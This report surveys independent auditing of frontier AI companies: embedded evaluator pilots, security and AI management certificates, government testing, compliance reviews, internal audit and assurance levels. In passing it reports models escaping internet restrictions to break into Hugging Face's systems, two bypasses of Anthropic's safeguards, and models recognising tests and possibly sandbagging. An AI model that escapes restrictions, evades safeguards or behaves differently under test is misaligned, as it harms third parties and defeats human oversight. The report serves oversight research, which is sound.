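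Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in March. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company considerable control over whether Apollo can report facts that exist mainly in people's memories, such as why a manager overruled a warning.

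These terms still give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's earlier ones. In November 2025, the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released required written approval before any publication and treated unreleased models' outputs as confidential. Transluce and Apollo can now publish their own conclusions and say when redactions weaken the evidence. The rules on unreleased models have changed much less, at least for Transluce.

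OpenAI also gets time to fix problems before the public hears of them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessment that the company published in September 2026, along with four areas to assess (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if the finding is a weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that the company ignored a warning, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

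### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Demand for embedded evaluators grew after an incident in summer 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. According to GovAI, they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

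In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Employees at any company have very different levels of access, so Altman's promise needs a more exact meaning. GovAI proposes that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and that they receive anything else they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's pilots do not fulfil the promise by this measure. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's.

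Several researchers complained about the assessors' limited access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the access very narrow and said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack channels, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

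If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo's rules require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter an employee from reporting a manager's mistake. An evaluator with access to Slack might find the same mistake without anyone reporting it.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and was one of three safety employees the company fired that autumn. Korbak therefore knows firsthand what outside investigators need, but may also hold a grievance. Transluce and Apollo agreed to terms that support the main criticism, so it does not depend on Korbak's word.

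OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

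It is reasonable to start with narrow access. GovAI notes that on-site evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets or uncover matters that create legal trouble, and that hosting them takes up staff time. The lack of standards is a weaker reason, because Anthropic offered wider access even though it also said there were none. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but finds they fall short of Altman's promise.

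OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than Altman's, and four negotiated pilots plausibly meet it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. That assessment should give an early sign of whether access will deepen.

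### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

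Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This access comes close to GovAI's definition and lets METR see much more than Transluce will at OpenAI. GovAI describes Amodei's commitment as ongoing, whereas Transluce and Apollo have agreed to fixed periods at OpenAI. GovAI prefers continuous assessment because it lets evaluators follow changes and check whether a repair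 still works months later.

Anthropic has also been working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and by mid-October was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

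METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to its arrangement with OpenAI on publication than on access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required removals and whether its own findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR used this right in its heavily redacted November study of the pace of Anthropic's research, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

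Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Redacting such evidence is a bigger problem for readers than redacting evidence that clearly supports one interpretation, because they can read METR's interpretation but cannot check whether another fits better.

### What had been completed by December 2026

By early December, three of the five programmes below had produced public findings, and METR had taken part in all three.

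| Programme | Stage | Public findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Complete: one person tested some of the systems that monitor agents for three weeks | Several previously unknown weaknesses |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Complete: a six-day investigation of one incident | An account of the agents' behaviour, with the limits described above |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Under way | Two publications of 5 November |
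| Accenture at Anthropic | Announced on 18 September | None known |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Announced on 16 November; Transluce due to start in early December | None known |

METR's November assessment, which it described as high-access, appears to be the first published result of the October arrangement. It covered the risks from automating AI research, so it does not show whether Anthropic protects its model weights well or handles employees' complaints properly.

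Other companies have promised less. GovAI records that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, but it records no commitment from either to host one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even the existing commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. The agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover access and publication in some detail. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also guarantees that the board's safety committee will receive its findings, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to act on them.

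## What has been checked about security and governance?

METR's pilots and the embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic deal mainly with how AI models behave and how well companies monitor them. They leave open whether a company protects its models from theft, follows its own safety rules and makes sound decisions about releases. Several frontier AI companies have security and management certificates and have had models tested by the US government, which provides some evidence on these matters. Researchers have also designed reviews of whether a company follows its safety framework, and internal audit departments suited to AI companies, but there is much less public evidence that companies use either.

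### SOC 2 reports on security controls

A company that sells software to banks or hospitals usually has to show that it will keep their data safe. In the United States, companies commonly do this with a SOC 2 report, for which an outside accountant examines the controls that protect the company's information systems. A control is a routine that prevents or catches a problem, such as closing an employee's account on the day the employee leaves. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. Umesh (2026) notes that the accountants who apply them are licensed and independent (*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

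The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, including how the company responds to break-ins, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The company also chooses which systems the accountant will examine and designs its own controls to meet the criteria. For example, it has to limit access to authorised people, but it can do so with hardware keys, fingerprint readers or some other method.

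In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether they worked over a period of months. Suppose 300 people left the company during that period. The accountant might pick 25 of them and check how quickly the company closed their accounts. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the accountant describes the lapse in the report but may still give a favourable opinion overall. Reading a SOC 2 report therefore tells someone much more than knowing that the company has one.

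According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers four of the five categories. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. Only customers with accounts on the portal can read the report.

The public can at least see which products the auditors covered. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for organisations as falling under SOC 2 or two international standards for security and privacy. They include ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API that developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The list does not include the consumer version of ChatGPT or the systems on which OpenAI trains and tests new models.

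This limit mattered in the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026. OpenAI held security certificates at the time, but their published scope consists of products for customers, and the models broke out during internal testing. The auditors had therefore not necessarily missed anything, but a customer who read the SOC 2 report as a judgement on OpenAI's security in general would have misunderstood it.

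The AICPA may soon change the SOC 2 criteria. It has published a draft revision and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

Unlike SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 was written specifically for AI. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose measures to deal with them, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct faults. An auditor from a certification firm checks that these steps are in place and that staff carry them out.

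Certification firms have only recently started doing this. ANAB, an American body that accredits them, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a certification firm.

A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without keeping risk below any particular level. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". An annex lists possible controls, but the company decides which apply and gives its reasons for leaving others out. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

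Suppose a company finds that its new model gives a beginner modest help in growing a dangerous virus, and its written policy lets a vice-president accept a risk of this size. If the vice-president signs off, staff file the assessment, and managers schedule a review for six months later, the auditor may find the management system in order. To object to the release itself, the auditor would need a limit on how much help is too much, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not set.

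Certification firms sometimes state how little a certificate guarantees. EY CertifyPoint has certified a Google quality management system under another standard, ISO 9001. According to the fine print, the assessors checked only samples, so the certificate should not be taken as a guarantee that the organisation performs well. ISO 9001 is not about AI, but it also sets requirements for a management system and lets the organisation set its own targets.

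Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports the claim that the company runs a management process that meets the standard. Companies describe their certificates more generously. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, presents accredited certifications such as ISO/IEC 42001 as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". A reader might wrongly conclude that outsiders have endorsed the danger thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The certificate is still useful, because a company without clear responsibilities or written risk assessments would probably handle a dangerous finding badly, and an auditor can detect those gaps.

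### Which companies hold which certificates

Four companies publish enough to be compared. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the scope of each of its certificates, and Anthropic lists the certificates for its commercial products. Google Cloud has a similar list for the version of Gemini it sells to cloud customers. xAI's *Security* states that the company complies with SOC 2 Type 2 and refers customers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement to another site for details. The table also includes ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security that works much like ISO/IEC 42001.

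| Company | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2, for the API and business versions of ChatGPT | Yes, for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Yes, for consumer and business products and models |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2, for commercial products | Yes, for commercial products | Yes, for commercial products |
| Google | Yes, for Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes, for Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes, for Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
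| xAI | Type 2, with details only under a nondisclosure agreement | Not stated publicly | No certificate stated |

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a broader scope than its security certificates, since it includes consumer products and the models themselves. But it covers how OpenAI manages these products and models, so a customer cannot learn from it how the models perform in tests for dangerous capabilities.

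In its safety framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards it considers in annual reviews. Any company can consult a standard in this way without being audited, but a reader could easily mistake the reference for a certificate.

### AIUC-1 and tests of AI agents

AIUC-1 covers the behaviour of AI products in more depth. It is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its audits include technical tests of the agent, so the auditor can observe whether it resists an attack instead of relying on a policy that requires it to. The audit firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February. According to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new abilities, research and incidents.

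In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had earned the AIUC-1 certificate after an audit by Schellman. Fieldguide is a typical candidate because it sells an agent for a particular job and needs cautious customers to trust it. AIUC-1 is not on the lists of certificates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, or on Google's list for Gemini for Google Cloud.

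The AICPA and AIUC are combining their approaches. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. A customer would learn both whether the company's security controls worked and how its agent behaved under test. The offering is in pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

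Quarterly tests are an improvement, because a company may change the model behind an agent several times a year. But the tests cover a narrower set of risks than the ones that worry most researchers. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents. A business that buys a customer-service agent wants to know whether it will leak private data or promise refunds that don't exist. The business has less reason to pay for an investigation into whether the developer's unreleased model could help make a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

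Desai, whose firm sells these audits and so has an interest in their reputation, reasonably warns that if an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope that excludes major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

### Tests by the US government

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* dates CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements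 to five. The five do not include Meta, which took part in METR's pilot that spring.

All five agreements are voluntary. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Specialists from across the government can take part through a task force on AI and national security and can do some of the work in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer.

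Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on those questions but not how much the model knows. Without the safeguards, the tester can find out what a criminal might obtain after defeating them, or after stealing the weights and running the model elsewhere. A worrying result makes protecting the weights more urgent, but the tester learns nothing about how well the company protects them.

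Testing safeguards can lead directly to repairs. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier work with the centre revealed two ways around the company's safety mechanisms. One was to claim that a human had already done a review, and the other was to substitute characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

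CAISI examines models, but an auditor of company practice would need to examine much more. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a power station's control software, and tells the developer. An auditor would want to know who at the company read the finding, whether anyone proposed delaying the release, who made the final decision, and whether a later test showed that the fix worked. The auditor would check emails, minutes and interviews, none of which CAISI's testers need in order to test a model well. NIST says that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide what to do about a finding.

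CAISI can measure whether one model is better than another at finding software flaws, but NIST's announcement of the agreements also sets no level of ability at which a developer should hold a model back. Without such a level, knowing that CAISI has tested a model does little to help the public judge whether releasing it was wise.

The announcement gives the number of evaluations but doesn't name the models or report any results. Some secrecy about dangerous details is reasonable, but CAISI could disclose, with little risk, that it found a serious problem and the developer fixed it before release. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its work changes what companies release and how, which the number of evaluations doesn't show.

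CAISI's position is also insecure. According to SecureWorld, it has no permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days because White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Because politicians can reshape the centre so quickly, it may struggle to assure the public that its tests will continue on the same terms.

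### Reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework

Certificates and model tests don't show whether a company kept the promises in its safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at GovAI proposed that an independent outsider assess this directly. They expected such reviews to make companies more likely to comply and to give confidence to people inside and outside the company. They also noted that sensitive information might leak, the company would have to pay for the review, and a bad result could harm its reputation. They thought practices from other industries could partly solve these problems.

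The researchers set out six choices for anyone designing a review, and suggested a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each:

1. who conducts the review;
2. what information the reviewer can use;
3. how the reviewer assesses compliance;
4. what outsiders learn about the review;
5. how the findings affect the development and deployment of models;
6. when the review happens.

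An example shows how these choices depend on one another. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to give any model above a stated threshold safeguards that a safety committee has approved. The reviewer can divide the promise into smaller questions. Did the test come before the release? Did the company release the version it tested? Was the model above the threshold? Did the committee approve the safeguards, and were they running on launch day?

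An accountant could answer the first of these questions by comparing two dates. To decide whether the model was really above the threshold, the reviewer would need the test results and enough knowledge of biology and AI to notice a weak test. To answer the question about launch day, the reviewer would need records from the live system. A company that chose a general audit firm and gave it only policy documents would therefore get reliable answers about its paperwork but hardly any about its safeguards.

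An overall compliance figure can hide a serious failure. If a company followed nineteen of twenty rules, a reviewer could accurately report "95 per cent compliance", but that would be nearly useless if the broken rule was the one about testing before release. A list with a result for every rule would let readers judge for themselves, although the company might have to withhold details about its security.

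A reviewer who comes before a release can warn the company while it still has time to wait, but has no records yet of how the safeguards perform with real users. Those records can be studied a year later, when any harm from a rushed release may already have happened. An annual review with a short check before each major release would cover both, but would cost more.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found little evidence that outside checks covered compliance with safety frameworks. METR's review of 5 November 2026 has since covered part of this at Anthropic by considering whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A full compliance review would also examine what the framework requires at that threshold, whether Anthropic did it, and whether the company kept its promises about security,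 reporting and internal complaints.

### Internal audit

An internal audit department works inside an organisation all year, while outside reviewers come only for a time and see what the company agrees to show them. It checks whether the organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and it reports directly to the board of directors so that the managers whose work it examines cannot suppress its findings. The profession dates back to the 1930s, and such departments are now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Gomez and colleagues worked out how a frontier AI company could use one to control catastrophic risks.

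An internal audit can provide evidence that outside auditors and regulators use, though it is not itself an outside examination and the public seldom sees the result. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage the gravest risks adequately. The code does not specify who does this work, and Gomez and colleagues wanted to show how internal auditors could do it.

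Gomez and colleagues divide what an audit can cover into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. At the system level, they check the technology and routines around the model, such as weight protection, access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they examine board oversight, safety committees, the conditions for releasing a model, and who can override a decision.

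Outside checks have so far concentrated on models. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive, can delay releases and soon go out of date because attackers invent new tricks. They also don't protect against theft of the weights. Audits of systems go out of date more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as the cheapest, the least disruptive and the slowest to go out of date, since companies rarely change who has the power to stop a release.

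A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and expose its secrets to fewer people, but the company they examine pays their salaries. An outside firm looks more independent but has to learn how the company works and needs access to its most sensitive systems. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a combination, in which a chief audit executive inside the company directs the work and brings in specialists. The executive could, for example, show a biologist the results of one set of tests without giving them access to the rest of the company's research.

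Any of these arrangements may work poorly at a fast-moving company with a powerful founder. If the founder dominates the board, reporting directly to the board gives the auditor little protection. An independent board committee, like the one the White House accord calls for, would help only if its members were willing to disagree with the founder.

The usual annual audit plan fits poorly with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three between annual audits. They consider quarterly or half-yearly audits, quick reviews after particular events, and continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive. More frequent audits give the board fresher information but take more of the safety staff's time, so they favour different frequencies for different subjects. For instance, a company might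 check access to its model weights continuously and the workings of its safety committee once a year.

An auditor can learn how a company is supposed to work from structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, and procedural information, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls. To find out how the company actually works, the auditor also needs access to operational information, such as interviews and incident records, and technical information, such as logs, code and test results. For example, a policy might require two people to approve every copy of the model weights, while the logs show that one engineer has been approving copies alone since June.

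Technical access improves an audit but also gives thieves another way into the company's systems, because an auditor's laptop or password can be stolen. To reduce this risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company give auditors different levels of access according to their task, keep the most sensitive material in a closed environment, and limit how long auditors can use it and how much they can retrieve at once.

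Gomez and colleagues also found that, when their paper appeared, external checks largely left out the risks of using powerful models inside a company before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* began to fill this gap a few months later. The paper's finding about company-wide governance is less outdated, because pilots since then have mostly not examined governance.

### Which practices outsiders have examined

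The table below combines these checks with the pilots at AI companies. "Published pilot" means outsiders examined the practice at one or more companies and published at least some findings. "Private" means the findings went mainly to the company, its customers or the government. "Not covered" means none of these checks examined the practice, although a company may have commissioned a private review without announcing it. The table excludes internal audits, because the company carries them out itself or keeps the results for its board.

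| Practice | Outside examination | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Published pilot, and private | METR reviewed Anthropic's own tests and ran new ones on agents at four companies. CAISI tests models from five developers and keeps most results private. |
| Safeguards against misuse | Private | Anthropic's work with CAISI exposed ways around its safeguards, and a few findings became public. |
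| Internal deployment | Published pilot | METR examined agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and tested the monitoring at Anthropic. |
| Protection of model weights | Private, and only indirectly | SOC 2 auditors test security controls around products. OpenAI's public list of what they cover does not mention weights. |
| Incident handling | Private, in part | SOC 2 criteria cover the response to security incidents. METR and Redwood Research published an account of how OpenAI's models behaved in one incident. |
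| Whistleblowing | Not covered | METR asked Anthropic in 2025 whether employees had made formal complaints connected with its sabotage report, but did not assess how they can raise concerns. |
| Board oversight | Not covered | Transluce will send its findings to a board committee at OpenAI, but its task is to assess OpenAI's tests. |
| Release decisions | Not covered | CAISI tests models before release, but the developers decide what to do with the results. |

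## How far can the findings of a voluntary audit be trusted?

Outside examinations of AI companies differ in which practices they cover and in how much confidence their findings deserve. Confidence in a finding is separate from how strict the criteria are. An auditor might spend a year establishing beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows a very lax rule, or spend two days and wrongly conclude that it follows a strict one. An auditor can also be very sure that a company's safeguards are bad.

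### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels so that auditors could state how far others should rely on their conclusions, as auditors in other industries do when they distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. At higher levels, auditors have more time and access, take less on trust, and are more likely to notice if the company deceives them. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon afterwards.

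| Level | Assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

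Suppose a company says it tests every new model before release to see whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The level of the audit determines what an auditor can establish about this claim.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one AI system, mostly from the outside. They question several versions of it, with the company's filters on and off, and read the answers and the chain of thought. They also interview a few key staff and receive a little non-public information, such as an organisation chart and written statements about training. The auditor could run their own biology tests and would notice if the model readily gave dangerous help. But they would largely have to take the company's word that it had run its own tests before release and that no other version existed. An AAL-1 audit can reveal obvious faults, but it offers almost no protection against a company that deliberately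 hides something.

At AAL-2, the auditor spends months examining the company's practices as well as its models. The company provides samples of training and testing logs, records of its computing use, minutes of decisions, information on past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. The auditor can repeat some of the company's biology tests to check the reported results, read the record of the release decision, and confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks would reveal whether the company had been careless or had reported only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so a secret training run could escape notice.

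AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor stays for years, has full access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also uses compute accounting, tracking what the company's computers were doing so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap. If the company had released a model without testing it for biological risks, the auditor would probably know at the time. AAL-3 still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious outsider would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

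AAL-4 is meant for a suspicious outsider. Several independently selected teams inspect sites at short notice, interview staff, check the hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. This level is modeled on arms control and could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. It still requires some trust, because someone might find a way to cheat that the designers had not imagined.

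Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, companies that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Both levels assume a basically honest company, so one that wanted to conceal a serious problem could probably pass at either. These levels may still be a sensible place to start, since AAL-3 looked very difficult in January and AAL-4 infeasible.

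The paper places the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1. Several of its authors work at organisations that carry out such examinations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they had no obvious reason to rate the field low. The later pilots are harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, but METR stated none in the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report*. In that pilot, METR considered companies as a whole and received non-public information about monitoring, as an auditor would at AAL-2. It also relied on the companies' word on some important points, which is more typical of AAL-1.

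### Evidence that the company chooses

An auditor who sees only what the company hands over may reach a well-reasoned conclusion from unrepresentative evidence. METR's assurance checklist addresses part of this problem by making the company accountable for what it left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also pick log entries at random, compare private documents with public ones, and offer employees a protected way to report omissions. They also suggest that auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records.

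Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. An engineer can explain in five minutes which of two hundred dashboards anyone looks at, while an outsider might take weeks to work it out.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows the benefits and limits of negotiated access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July 2026. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. METR and Redwood Research planned to stay two days. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data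 and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of records.

The extra visits helped METR's investigators correct a mistake. They had thought one word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had published after two days, the error might well have stayed in the report. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but METR had no right to demand them.

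OpenAI also influenced what the public could read. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR also adjusted the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to rely on METR for this, because only METR, OpenAI and Redwood can compare the versions.

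Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day. METR had not seen that account before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of METR's work, so the same-day release does not mean that METR had checked it.

### Findings that go out of date

A financial audit covers a past period, such as last year's accounts, but people usually read an AI audit to learn about the models a company is using now. The company may have changed those models since the audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

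A company can make an audit finding out of date without releasing a new model. It can give an existing model access to the web, relax a filter or let the model remember past conversations, and any of these can change what the model does in practice even though its weights stay the same. Suppose an auditor finds in April that a model cannot help much with a cyberattack, and in May the company connects it to a tool that runs code. A customer who relies on the April finding in June could be making a mistake, even though the finding was correct when the auditor made it.

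METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published two months after the period it covered, found that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. This warning is a good reason not to apply METR's finding to the models of December, though it does not mean that METR was wrong about those of March.

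With voluntary testing, a company can also skip a model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The gap was temporary, because UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but customers who used Mythos 5.1 in the meantime could not rely on an earlier model's results.

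Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat their findings as temporary. The auditor would list the conditions a conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when one of them changed. The auditor would also review fast-changing practices more often than slow-changing ones, as Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The main difficulty is deciding which changes matter, because companies adjust their systems constantly and auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should invalidate an earlier result.

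### Models that recognise a test

Even fresh and complete evidence can mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. It might deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than usual. METR raised this possibility in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, and it has since become a much larger problem.

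UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The finding does not show that the model behaved differently, because a model can consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as usual. But testers have to ask, in nearly every case, whether they saw the model's normal behaviour.

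Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 50 tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects nothing during 100 tasks, a tester has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing the harmful behaviour at least once. If it suspects a test in 96 of the 100, only the other four can reveal the behaviour, and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, so the second figure is a bad case rather than a forecast. To estimate the real chance, testers need to know how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour.

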